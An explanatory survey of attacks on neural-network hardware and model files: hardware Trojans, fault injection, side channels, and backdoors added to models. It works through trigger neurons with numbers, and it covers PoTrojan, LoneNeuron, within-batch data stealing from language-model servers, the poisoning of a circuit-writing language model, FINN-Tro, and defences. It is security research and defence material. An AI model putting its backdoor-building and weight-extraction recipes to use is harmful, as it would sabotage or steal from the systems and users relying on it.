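# Security threats to neural network hardware: sabotage by hidden neurons, circuits and kill switches, and data theft through side channels

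## How a neural network runs on a chip and where it can be attacked

A neural network is a computer program that uses numbers learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. While the network runs, those numbers are stored in a chip's memory and pass through its circuits. Someone who can reach the chip, or the code that drives it, can therefore attack the network even if the network itself has no flaw. Some attacks sabotage the network by making it misclassify chosen inputs or by causing a denial of service, which means making a system useless by stopping it or destroying its accuracy. A kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip or model on command, also counts as sabotage, whether its maker hides it or declares it openly. Other attacks steal the learned numbers, the network's design or the data that people feed into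 it.

### One image through a small classifier

A classifier might have to decide whether a four-pixel picture shows a bright bar down the left side or across the top. In one such picture, the top two pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.1 and the bottom two have 0.9 and 0.2, so the bar runs down the left.

The first layer of the network has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are learned numbers, and adds up the products. In the first neuron, the weights are +1 for the two left pixels and −1 for the two right ones, which gives 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.4. In the second, they are +1 for the top pixels and −1 for the bottom ones, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.2. Each sum then goes through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neurons' outputs, called activations, are 1.4 and 0.

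The second layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's sum is the raw score, or logit, of its class. With weights 2 and −1, the class "left bar" gets 2 × 1.4 − 1 × 0 = 2.8. With weights −1 and 2, the class "top bar" gets −1.4. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit, in this case "left bar".

Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a layer:

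y_j = f(Σ_i W_ij x_i + b)

Here the x_i are the inputs, the W_ij are the weights, f is the activation function and b is the bias, another learned number, which is zero in the example. Without f, any number of layers would be equivalent to one linear operation. Training means searching for good weights, and inference means running the network once the weights are fixed.

A single wrong weight can change the output of such a small network. If the 2 in the "left bar" neuron becomes −2, that neuron's logit drops to −2.8, and the network outputs "top bar", whose logit of −1.4 is now the highest. The usual floating-point format stores the sign in a single bit, so flipping that bit is enough to cause this error.

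### The same steps in hardware

An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks fast. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its data centres since 2015, is old, but *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes it in enough detail to trace how data moves through it. An ordinary server, the host, sends the TPU instructions and input data over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. The input goes into a buffer on the chip. The weights are stored in 8 GiB of memory (DRAM) beside the chip and stream into a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum.

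Every unit in such a grid holds one weight, as *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) explains. The top unit of a column multiplies the first input by its weight and passes the product down. Each unit below adds its own product, and the finished sum comes out at the bottom. Four units in one column would produce the 1.4 in the example. The TPU then collects the sums, applies the activation function in another unit and returns the activations to the buffer as input for the next layer. After the last layer, it writes the result back to the host's memory. Newer chips, such as the accelerator in *M100* (2026), keep this order, sending sums from an array of multiply-accumulate units to an output buffer, through an activation pipeline and into memory.

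Moving the numbers takes far more energy than computing with them. *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) puts the energy of one DRAM access at about 700 times that of a 32-bit addition on 45-nanometre chips. Designers therefore have the chip fetch a weight once and use it on many inputs, in a fixed and regular pattern. That regularity helps an attacker who watches the memory connection. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the sequence of writes and reads shows where each layer begins and how large it is. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) points out that encrypting the data does not hide the memory addresses.

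### Four kinds of attack

Suppose an attacker wants to turn the 2 of the example into −2, or to find out that it is a 2.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which is the input, count or signal that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. In a neural network chip, the payload could be a few gates that reverse the sign of one weight on its way to the multiplier. Other payloads leak data or drain a battery. The trigger has to be rare, because the manufacturer tests finished chips and would notice a fault in ordinary operation. Lee and colleagues list triggers such as an unusual data value, a sequence of unusual images, or many reads of the same memory address. A few Trojans have no trigger and are always on, but escape notice by affecting only certain images.

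The attacker can also change the model instead of the chip, by editing the stored weights or adding neurons or operations to the network. The result is often a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The terms "trigger" and "payload" apply to backdoors as they do to Trojans, but an owner who finds a tampered model file can replace it, whereas nobody can patch a circuit in silicon.

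Fault injection means causing errors in a working chip by physical or electrical means. Attackers can disturb the clock or the power supply, use a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, or use Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the neighbouring rows. Most random errors do a network little harm because its answer depends on very many weights at once, but chosen errors can do serious harm. In one attack that Lee and colleagues review, flipping 10 to 20 bits reduced a network to guessing, though the attacker needed to know all the weights to pick those bits. In another experiment, on a programmable chip, disturbing the clock in 0.1% of cycles cut accuracy badly and required no knowledge of the model.

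A side channel is information that leaks unintentionally from a computation, for example through its power use, electromagnetic emission or running time. An attacker can exploit it without changing anything, usually for model extraction, which means recovering a model's architecture, its weights, or a working copy of it. A recording of power use or emission over time is called a trace. In some traces, the boundaries between layers are visible to the naked eye. To recover a single weight, the attacker predicts the power use for every candidate value and picks the candidate whose prediction correlates best with the traces.

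The four kinds of attack partly overlap. A Trojan can leak secrets through a side channel it creates, and an attacker can work out the weights by comparing faulty outputs with correct ones.

### What an attacker can reach on different chips

How a neural network can be attacked depends largely on whether the attacker has physical access to the device. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) contrasts cloud servers, where strangers share a processor, with "edge" devices such as cameras and drones, whose owner can attach a probe.

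A graphics processor (GPU) is the most exposed to other software, because it runs many kinds of program and cloud companies let several customers share one. In an attack called Leaky DNN, researchers recovered details of a network's architecture from the delays that occur when a GPU switches between users. Physical access makes more attacks possible. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, which extracted entire models from unencrypted PCIe traffic between the host computer and the GPU. The connection between a GPU and its memory is harder to tap when the memory is stacked inside the GPU's package, but many consumer cards still use separate memory chips. GPUs also emit strong magnetic signals, according to *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), but a probe picks up the combined signal of many units working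 at once.

TPUs and other fixed-function accelerators are also highly parallel, but they leak less information through timing. Their operations run in a fixed order with no branches that depend on the data, so an attacker can time a whole layer but would struggle to time a single multiplication. Only the operator can physically probe a TPU in Google's data centre, whereas small accelerators in edge devices lack that protection.

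An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the user sets by loading a configuration file, so anyone who controls the file controls the circuit. When several users share one FPGA in the cloud, a malicious user can remotely carry out attacks that usually require physical access. They can configure a neighbouring part of the chip as a sensor that records the victim's power use, or as a circuit that injects faults by disturbing the shared power supply.

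Microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in appliances and sensors, carry out operations largely one after another, so their traces are easier to read. On some, even the time taken to compute ReLU depends on the input value. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that Maji and colleagues recovered networks from three microcontrollers with simple power and timing analysis. The emissions are weak, so measuring them can require expensive probes and opening the chip's package.

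On all these chips, an attacker must recover much more to steal a neural network than to steal a cryptographic key. A key has 128 or 256 bits and is used in a published algorithm, while a network can have billions of weights in an architecture the attacker does not know. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason many attacks recover only the architecture or the class of an input, which in a medical device may be a diagnosis.

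### From design to deployment

Many parties handle a chip before it runs anything. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. In its analysis, a Trojan can enter the silicon at only three of them: design, integration and manufacturing. Side channels matter mainly once the chip is in use.

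At the design stage, the danger is a malicious engineer, who would know which internal conditions are rare enough to make good triggers for a Trojan. At the integration stage, chip firms combine their own design blocks with ready-made ones bought from other companies. A seller could hide a Trojan in a block, but a block can also be risky without malice. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, simulated the module that receives configuration requests in NVDLA, an accelerator design published by Nvidia. The module accepted all 31 test requests, and monitors detected 30 of them reaching other parts of the accelerator, with no check on whether the sender was authorized. Whether this makes a finished product vulnerable depends on what the buyer builds around the module.

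Attackers can also compromise a chip through the software used to design it, and language models that write circuit code give them more ways to do so. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes RTL-Breaker, an attack that plants a backdoor in such a model by poisoning its training data. When an engineer's request contains a rare trigger word such as "robust", the model writes a circuit that contains a Trojan or is needlessly slow. The code is valid and can pass the standard functional checks. *RTLGuard* (2026) therefore treats the origin and integrity of the circuit-writing model as a supply-chain weakness in its own right.

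The finished layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm have no foundries of their own, as *ATTRITION* (2022) notes. Researchers disagree about how much of a threat the foundry poses. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) cites a government finding that it was the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer a greater threat. On their ten-point scale, the threat of Trojan insertion by conspirators at every stage falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scores show only a ranking, and they are based on reasoning about access and knowledge, not on counts of incidents. The manufacturer ranks lower partly because it must add circuitry to the layout, which inspectors can find.

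Inspecting chips under an electron microscope looks like a weaker defence since *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). Chips consist of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library. The paper examined four libraries, from 90 to 28 nanometres, and in all of them found cells with different functions that look the same, or nearly the same, in images of the chip's back. Many of these pairs are opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Swapping one for the other adds nothing to the layout, and could be done by a single employee with access to the design files or an outsider who intercepts them on the way to the foundry. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs. A foundry might also alter only some chips in a batch, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022)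 describes, so taking a few apart doesn't show that the others are safe. Factory tests can miss tampering too. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a foundry or block vendor alters multiply-accumulate units so that they pass the tests but wear out early.

A dishonest tester can let altered chips through, and whoever later loads the secret keys into a chip can copy them. Firmware, the low-level software stored in the device, is the next point of attack. NIST has described 98 scenarios in which a weakness in hardware, including the code inside it, leads to a security failure. Drivers on the host matter as much. On the first TPU, the driver wrote the weights into the accelerator's memory, so anyone who controlled the driver could change the model without altering the circuit. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip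 identifying its hardware and the software it is running, is meant to expose such changes.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers of a chip in use by their level of access. The weakest is a remote user who can only send requests. Next is someone who controls the operating system, such as a cloud administrator, followed by someone who can read the hardware's performance counters or run programs alongside the victim's. The strongest has physical access to the device.

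### Questions for comparing attacks

Published attacks start from such different assumptions that a bare success rate means little. Four questions make them comparable.

An attacker may need a job at a foundry, an account on a shared server or an hour alone with a camera. A description of the access needed should also cover what the attacker must already know, since an attack that requires the full list of weights is useless for stealing them.

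The right defence depends on what the attacker changes or measures. Encrypting memory stops a thief from reading the weights out of DRAM, but it doesn't stop a Trojan in the multiplier, because the multiplier works on decrypted numbers.

A network's architecture is worth less to an attacker than its weights, and a general loss of accuracy is easier to notice than a wrong answer on one chosen image. What an attacker gains can also depend on the conditions of the attack. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) lists studies that recovered input images only where the object stood out clearly from its background, or that identified a network only from a short list of candidates.

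An attack's success can depend heavily on whether the target is a simulator, a development board or a commercial product. Lee and colleagues describe a correlation attack that recovered weights from a simple research accelerator. Other researchers tried to attack a commercial edge accelerator whose internal design they did not know, and they did not fully succeed even with very basic networks.

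## Neurons and operations added to a model: PoTrojan, LoneNeuron and theft within a batch

One way to sabotage a model through its files is to add a neuron that outputs zero for almost every input and a positive number for one chosen pattern.

### A trigger neuron with three pixels

Suppose a small classifier receives three pixels, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. The attacker adds a neuron that computes

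h = ReLU(a − b + c − 1.5)

For the pattern (1, 0, 1), the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so h is 0.5. For the other seven patterns, a − b + c is at most 1, so the sum is negative and h is zero. The neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore make it active only for the trigger pattern, (1, 0, 1).

The payload is the outgoing weight. Suppose the clean network gives (1, 0, 1) a logit of 6 for the right class and 2 for a wrong one. The attacker connects the new neuron to the wrong class with a weight of 40, which adds 40 × 0.5 = 20 to that class's logit. The logits become 6 and 22, so the network outputs the wrong class. For every other pattern the neuron adds 40 × 0 = 0, so an accuracy test that leaves out (1, 0, 1) does not detect the added neuron.

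Changing the bias of the same neuron from −1.5 to +1.5 turns it into a denial-of-service attack. The sum is then at least 0.5 for all eight patterns, so the neuron always adds 20 or more to the logit of the same class. Unless the clean logits differ by more than that, the network assigns every picture to this class. The first accuracy test would reveal the problem, so the attacker would have to make the change after testing.

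### PoTrojan

*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to full-size networks. The attacker either sells trained models or downloads an open one, adds neurons and passes it on. The existing weights don't change, so the model makes no more errors on ordinary inputs than before.

The first example is a toy network that converts four-bit binary numbers to decimal. The added neuron sums the four bits and outputs 1 only if the total is 4, which happens only for 1111. Its outgoing weight of −1 lowers the network's output from 14.922 to 13.922, so the network converts 1111 to 14 instead of 15. The outputs for the other fifteen inputs do not change.

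For an image classifier, the attacker picks one picture as the trigger, runs it through the clean model and records the weighted sum of activations that will reach the new neuron. The neuron fires only when the sum equals that value. This exact match needs an unusual activation function that is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. Zou and colleagues also built the trigger from three neurons with ordinary step functions. One fires if the sum is at least the recorded value, another if the sum is no more than a tiny margin above that value, and the third only if both of the others fire.

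The outgoing weights do something more precise than adding 20 to a logit. The attacker runs a picture of the target class through the clean model and records the input z_j of each neuron in the next layer. The outgoing weight to neuron j is then

w_j = z_j(target picture) − z_j(trigger picture)

When the added neuron outputs 1, the next layer receives the same values that the target picture would have produced, so the model gives the same output as it would for that picture. An attacker who has no picture of the target class can instead adjust the values of z_j step by step until the model outputs that class.

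The tests used AlexNet and VGG16, two image classifiers with 8 and 16 layers. Zou and colleagues chose five trigger pictures and tried the added neurons at every layer. Each trigger picture fired its own neurons every time, and none of 1,000 other pictures fired any. The true rate of accidental firing could still be as high as about 0.3%, but it is probably much lower because the neurons need an exact match to fire. When the neurons copied values from a target picture, the model's confidence in the false label equalled its confidence in that picture, which ranged from 20% to over 99%. When the values were found by search instead, its confidence was at least 91%.

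The main limitation, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attack works only with the specific input chosen for it. That suits an attacker who can submit an image file, but a camera is unlikely to reproduce the same picture exactly. One of the researchers told The Register, in *Creep learning*, that inserting the neurons meant adding values to the parameter files and changing the architecture code, and that nobody could yet do this remotely.

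### LoneNeuron

*LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that does not depend on a single picture. It adds one neuron after the first convolution layer, which slides small filters over the image and outputs maps of features such as edges and textures. The neuron reads one low-order binary digit from each of 32 values in these maps and fires if the digits match a secret string. Its output goes back into the feature maps and pushes the later layers towards the attacker's chosen class.

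To trigger it, the attacker changes a few pixels slightly until the 32 digits are correct. Many different changes work, even on the same image, and a desktop computer found 1,000 of them in two seconds or less. The trigger is therefore fixed in feature space (the first layer's outputs), but the pixels that produce it vary between attacks. The changes are also very hard to see. When Liu and colleagues showed students pairs of images, the students marked 4.5% of the altered images as different from the original, compared with 4.3% of the unaltered copies.

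An ordinary image matches a 32-digit binary string by chance with a probability of 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. In the researchers' tests, eight-digit strings produced about 39 accidental matches per 10,000 tries, as 2⁻⁸ predicts, and 32-digit strings produced none.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every image classifier in the study, including vision transformers, and accuracy on clean images did not change. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 92.59% with and without the neuron. On a speech recogniser, the attack changed about 75% of the targeted words as intended.

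Scanners for trained backdoors did not find the neuron, but other defences had some effect:

- Februus, which cuts out and repaints the regions that most influence the answer, reduced the success rate to 89% on traffic signs and 78% on CIFAR-10. The attackers got it back above 95% by choosing images whose altered pixels lay elsewhere.
- A method that prunes unusually sensitive neurons removed LoneNeuron from one network at a cost of about three points of accuracy. It failed on two smaller networks, and a different way of training the neuron defeated it on the first one too.
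- JPEG compression destroyed about 90% of the triggers. By embedding and compressing repeatedly, the attackers made over 90% survive at 80% quality.
- Retraining the whole network worked, because it changes the first layer and the old pixel changes no longer produce the secret string. With only 35,000 images to retrain on, though, large classifiers lost 3% to 15% in accuracy. Retraining only the last layers, the usual way to adapt a model, left the attack intact.

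*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) described backdoors that survive complete retraining from scratch, because the malicious logic is in the model's operations and new weights do not affect it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reviews an experiment in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after the model had learned new weights from clean data, while a backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

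### Changing weights in a running program

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that overwrites a few weights in the memory of a running program and leaves the model's files unchanged. The attacker must be able to run code on the machine, with administrator rights if necessary, and must know the model's weights, for instance from another copy of the same product. Someone with that much control could do plenty of other damage, but Costales and colleagues argue that altered weights are harder for investigators to interpret than malicious code and less likely to crash the program.

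To choose which weights to change, the attacker prepares training data in which some images carry a small mark and a false label. The gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error on that data, shows which weights matter most. The attacker retrains only those weights and writes the new values into memory.

The largest of the four models was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 46 million weights. Changing 1,000 of them, about 0.002%, made it assign 92.8% of marked images to the attacker's class and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 92.2%. In a model that steers a car, changing ten neighbouring weights in each of ten layers produced a right turn for 99.7% of marked images, although the researchers used a generous test that counted any angle within 30 degrees of the target. They also mention a crude version that would cause a denial of service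 by setting weights to zero or random values.

### Reading other users' results in a batch

An attacker can also use added operations to steal data. A server usually collects requests from several users into a batch and runs them through the model together, so that it doesn't have to fetch the weights separately for each one. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) broke this separation in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by editing the computation graph, which records a model's operations and how they connect. The attacker has to change the graph before the operator deploys the model, but afterwards needs only an ordinary account. Some of the added operations check whether a request begins with a secret phrase. If it does, others copy data between positions in the batch.

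In the "get" attack, the attacker receives the victim's output, and the victim notices nothing because they still receive it too. In the "set" attack, the victim receives the attacker's output. Both work every time the trigger fires, since they only copy memory. Neither reveals the victim's prompt, which the model has already processed by then. To extract the prompt, Küchler and colleagues used a "steer" attack, which shifts the model's internal activations so that it repeats the prompt in its answer. At the best layer, this worked in 88% to 100% of attempts on three small language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack.

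An attacker cannot normally choose who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult. Küchler and colleagues think the main danger comes from third parties who convert models to other formats or republish adapted versions. They are less worried about employees of leading AI companies, because code reviews there may deter them.

Their defence follows the flow of information through the graph before anyone uses the model. It gives every user's input a numbered label and works out which labels can reach each value. Storing every label would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and the largest. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels by the rule

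(p, q) ⋆ (r, s) = (min(p, r), max(q, s))

A value that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1), and one that depends only on user 3 has (3, 3). Their sum has the label (1, 3). Two different numbers in a label mean that data from at least two users have mixed, and no later operation can undo this. The model passes if every output carries only its own user's label. A rare trigger does not help the attacker, because the checker follows the connections in the graph and does not rely on test inputs.

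Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They proved that 361 had no leaks within the batch and found leaks in 269, but reached neither result for more than 1,000. The method works only if it can fix data sizes in advance and has a label rule for every operation, which is not the case for every model.

The leaks in the 269 files were unintended and came from a standard operation that rounds activations to 8 bits, spacing 256 levels evenly between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Suppose one user's activations run from 0 to 2.55. The levels are then 0.01 apart, and a value of 1.44 stays 1.44. If another user in the batch has an activation of 25.5, the spacing grows to 0.1 and the first user's 1.44 becomes 1.4. One user's data therefore affects another's result, though an attacker would probably struggle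 to learn much from this.

The checker's proofs hold only for the input sizes it examined, so an operator has to check every size in use. They also hold only if the server software handles requests correctly. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes an attack in which compromised serving software makes a GPU use the first user's stored data to compute other users' answers. The GPU runs only legitimate code, but with malicious parameters, and the model's graph does not change.

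### What inspection would catch

An owner can search a model's graph for parts that do not belong, or compare the model with a trusted copy. How well either check should work depends on what the attack changes.

| Attack | Inspecting the graph | Comparing with a trusted copy |
|---|---|---|
| PoTrojan | The pulse function stands out; the step-function version is less obvious | Reveals the added neurons |
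| LoneNeuron | The extra branch is visible but looks ordinary | Reveals the branch |
| Live Trojan attack | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing in the files; the owner would have to compare the weights in memory |
| Batch backdoor | The information-flow checker finds it | Reveals the added operations |

People have mostly failed to find these backdoors by inspection. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, only 21.8% of machine-learning practitioners said they would read a third-party model's source code. The researchers also showed LoneNeuron's seven lines of code to seven practitioners, and none saw an obvious warning sign. An anonymous reviewer of the paper objected to some unexplained numbers in the code, but attackers could hide those numbers among the model's weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a similar test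 with 14 participants and two models. After the participants learned that a backdoor might be present, one found it in one of the models, and nobody found it in the other. Several marked harmless parts as suspicious instead.

Automatic inspection works best when it can check a precise rule. The batch backdoor, for example, has to break the rule that no user's data may reach another user's output. PoTrojan and LoneNeuron break no comparable rule, since ordinary neurons also respond to particular patterns, so scanners look for suspicious structures in the model's graph instead. According to Childress and colleagues, one scanner has flagged possible backdoors in public models, but no published analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

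Comparison is more reliable if a clean original exists. The usual method is to compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The Open Source Security Foundation has a format in which a publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, and Nvidia signs its model versions this way. The hashes cover the weights as well as the graph, which matters because some attacks change only the weights. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin achieved a success rate of at least 96% by editing existing weights, without changing the graph.

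A signature doesn't protect the buyer if the publisher planted the backdoor, as PoTrojan's dishonest seller would. The buyer then has no clean copy for comparison and must rely on inspection, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) argue in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that whoever trains a model has a fundamental advantage over whoever uses it. Hashes also stop matching when someone legitimately converts a model to another format. The owner then has to compare the two graphs operation by operation, and Childress and colleagues note that operators rarely recheck a model after converting it.

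Software that runs a model can change its results even when every model file matches the original. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models. It can read and alter weights during training, and a version for Nvidia's TensorRT can change the logits of a clean model in use. None of the malware scanners they tried flagged it, and a valid signature on such an extension shows only who published it. Tampering through firmware can also leave the model's files unchanged.

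## Malicious circuits in an accelerator: from Clements and Lao to FINN-Tro

Even if the model's files, the software and the firmware are all genuine, the circuit that multiplies the weights may contain malicious circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, were the first to work out how such a Trojan could attack a neural network.

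### Choosing which neurons to alter

Clements and Lao assume an attacker who works at a foundry or sells design blocks. Because the trained weights are wired into the chip, the attacker knows them and the network's architecture, but not the training or test data. The attacker wants the chip to misclassify one chosen image without changing any of its other outputs.

The attacker picks a layer, runs the trigger picture through the network and records the activations. For every neuron in the layer, the attacker then calculates how the score of each class would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly. A good target lowers the score of the class the network currently predicts and raises the others. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, Clements and Lao rate neuron i by

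S_i = β_p |d_p⁻| + β_s Σ d_c⁺

Here d_p⁻ is the neuron's effect on the predicted class, counted only if negative, and d_c⁺ is its effect on another class c, counted only if positive. The two β factors weight these effects. The attacker raises the activation with the highest rating, recalculates, and repeats until the answer changes.

In the four-pixel classifier that distinguished a left bar from a top bar, the hidden activations were 1.4 and 0, and the logits were 2.8 for "left bar" and −1.4 for "top bar". Raising the first activation only strengthens "left bar", so that neuron's rating is 0. Raising the second by 1 lowers the "left bar" logit by 1 and raises the "top bar" logit by 2, so its rating is 3 if both factors are 1. Raising the second activation to 1.5 changes the logits to 1.3 and 1.6, and the network outputs "top bar".

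The altered activation has to stay within the range the circuit normally produces. The tanh activation function has a range of −1 to 1. ReLU has no upper limit in theory, but the chip's number format sets one. When a neuron reaches its limit, the attacker leaves it there and moves on to others. In the example, a limit of 1 would give logits of 1.8 and 0.6, so changing the second neuron alone would not be enough.

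In hardware, the trigger circuit compares the values entering the layer with those the chosen picture produces. When they match closely, a switch passes on the altered activations instead of the real ones. Clements and Lao sketched such circuits but tested the attack only in software.

They used seven-layer networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 99% accuracy. When the trigger looked like an ordinary digit and the goal was any wrong answer, the attack had to alter an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth hidden layer, or about two neurons. It worked for every trigger picture they tried. Forcing a particular wrong digit required altering about 23 neurons. The altered networks gave the same answers as the clean ones on the test data, so an accuracy test would not have detected the change.

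### A trigger image in memory traffic

Someone who sells a single block of a chip usually doesn't know which network the chip will run. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), presents a Trojan that works without this knowledge. The Trojan sits in the memory controller, which handles all the data passing between the accelerator and its DRAM.

The Trojan first has to find the input picture, which made up only 1.23% of the memory traffic for the image classifier AlexNet. It does so by counting reads and writes. A burst of writes marks the end of a layer. The last layers of an image classifier are usually fully connected, meaning that every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. These layers read many weights and write few results, so the Trojan can identify them by their high ratio of reads to writes. Whatever the accelerator reads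 after them must be a new picture.

A particular picture is hard to recognise at this point, because software has often cropped and resized it and the controller handles only 8 × 8 pixels at a time. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself, which survives rescaling. The Trojan converts each 8 × 8 piece to black and white and keeps the first one with a suitable share of black pixels as a reference. It compares later pieces with the reference pixel by pixel and fires when enough of them match. It then sets some of the activations to zero on their way to memory.

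The trigger picture activated the Trojan every time, even after blurring, rescaling, cropping or a rotation of up to five degrees. For 1.28 million ordinary photographs, the paper's table gives a false alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, but its text gives a rate ten times as high. Adding a second copy of the detection circuit eliminated the false alarms. When the Trojan put zeros into every convolution layer, accuracy fell by more than 90%.

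The Trojan takes up about 798 square micrometres in 28-nanometre technology, or 0.088% of the controller. The true share is probably smaller, because the controller's area comes from a simulation at 22 nanometres and a 28-nanometre controller would be larger. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, added a version that inserts a patch into the input picture to steer different networks towards a chosen class. This version takes up 0.0006% of the whole accelerator.

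### Silencing neurons to leak weights

A Trojan can also help a thief. In some analogue accelerators, each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell. The inputs arrive as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on one wire. If three cells pass 2, 3 and 5 microamperes, the wire carries 10, and that total does not reveal the current from each cell.

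A converter at the end of the column turns the current into spikes, which come faster when the current is larger. The converters use over 80% of the system's power, so their spikes are visible in a power trace, but the signals of many converters overlap. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a Trojan that separates the signals by adding a switchable short circuit beside every converter. When switched on, the short circuit diverts the current and silences the neuron.

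The attacker buys a device containing the Trojan and feeds it a picture with a secret pixel pattern, which silences all the converters but one. The next picture has a single active pixel, so only one cell supplies current. The attacker measures the spike frequency and looks up the matching weight in a library of reference traces. Repeating this for each cell recovers all the network's weights, although the test network had 40,000 in its first layer alone.

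Wu and colleagues worked in simulation because they had no access to a commercial design. They recovered over 90% of the weights with each of four memory technologies if the converters were precise enough. With one technology, they recovered only 64.1% using a coarse converter, but 97.1% using one with two more bits. The missing weights had little effect on the stolen copy's accuracy, which differed from the original's by at most 2.65 percentage points with 5-bit converters.

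### FINN-Tro

Few attackers have the access needed to alter a chip at a foundry or inside a purchased design block. With an FPGA, an attacker can instead compromise the software that generates the circuit. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit with a separate section for each layer. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) showed how a modified copy of FINN can add a Trojan to whatever it compiles.

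FINN converts the model into a graph of operations, simplifies the graph and adapts it to the hardware. It can check along the way that the model still gives the right output. It then assigns each layer a hardware design, writes C++ code for it and passes the code to another program, which produces the circuit. At this late stage, FINN-Tro's modified compiler marks the unit that computes the last layer and adds the Trojan to that unit's code. The attacker needs no access to the user's model or training data, and the model file and its weights do not change.

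FINN can also simulate the generated hardware, but it resets the circuit before each check and feeds in only one input, so a Trojan that counts inferences never counts past one.

In the altered unit, a buffer collects all the logits of a picture before passing them on to the part that picks the highest. Meanwhile a counter records how many pictures the circuit has processed. It can work as a trigger in two ways:

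- In periodic mode, the payload acts on every Nth picture, and the counter then starts again from zero.
- In persistent mode, the payload starts at the Nth picture and acts on every picture after it.

Ahmed and colleagues combined each mode with three payloads. Bias addition adds 255 to the logit of class 3, so that the network predicts this class. Logit swap exchanges the logits of two classes, such as 3 and 7, so that a picture of one gets the other's label. Bias subtraction subtracts 255 from the logit of class 3, stopping at zero, so that the network almost never predicts it.

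They ran all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA development board, with N set to 5. One network read MNIST digits and the other classified the photographs of CIFAR-10. The accuracies were:

| Payload | MNIST, periodic | MNIST, persistent | CIFAR-10, periodic | CIFAR-10, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Bias addition | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
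| Logit swap | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Bias subtraction | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

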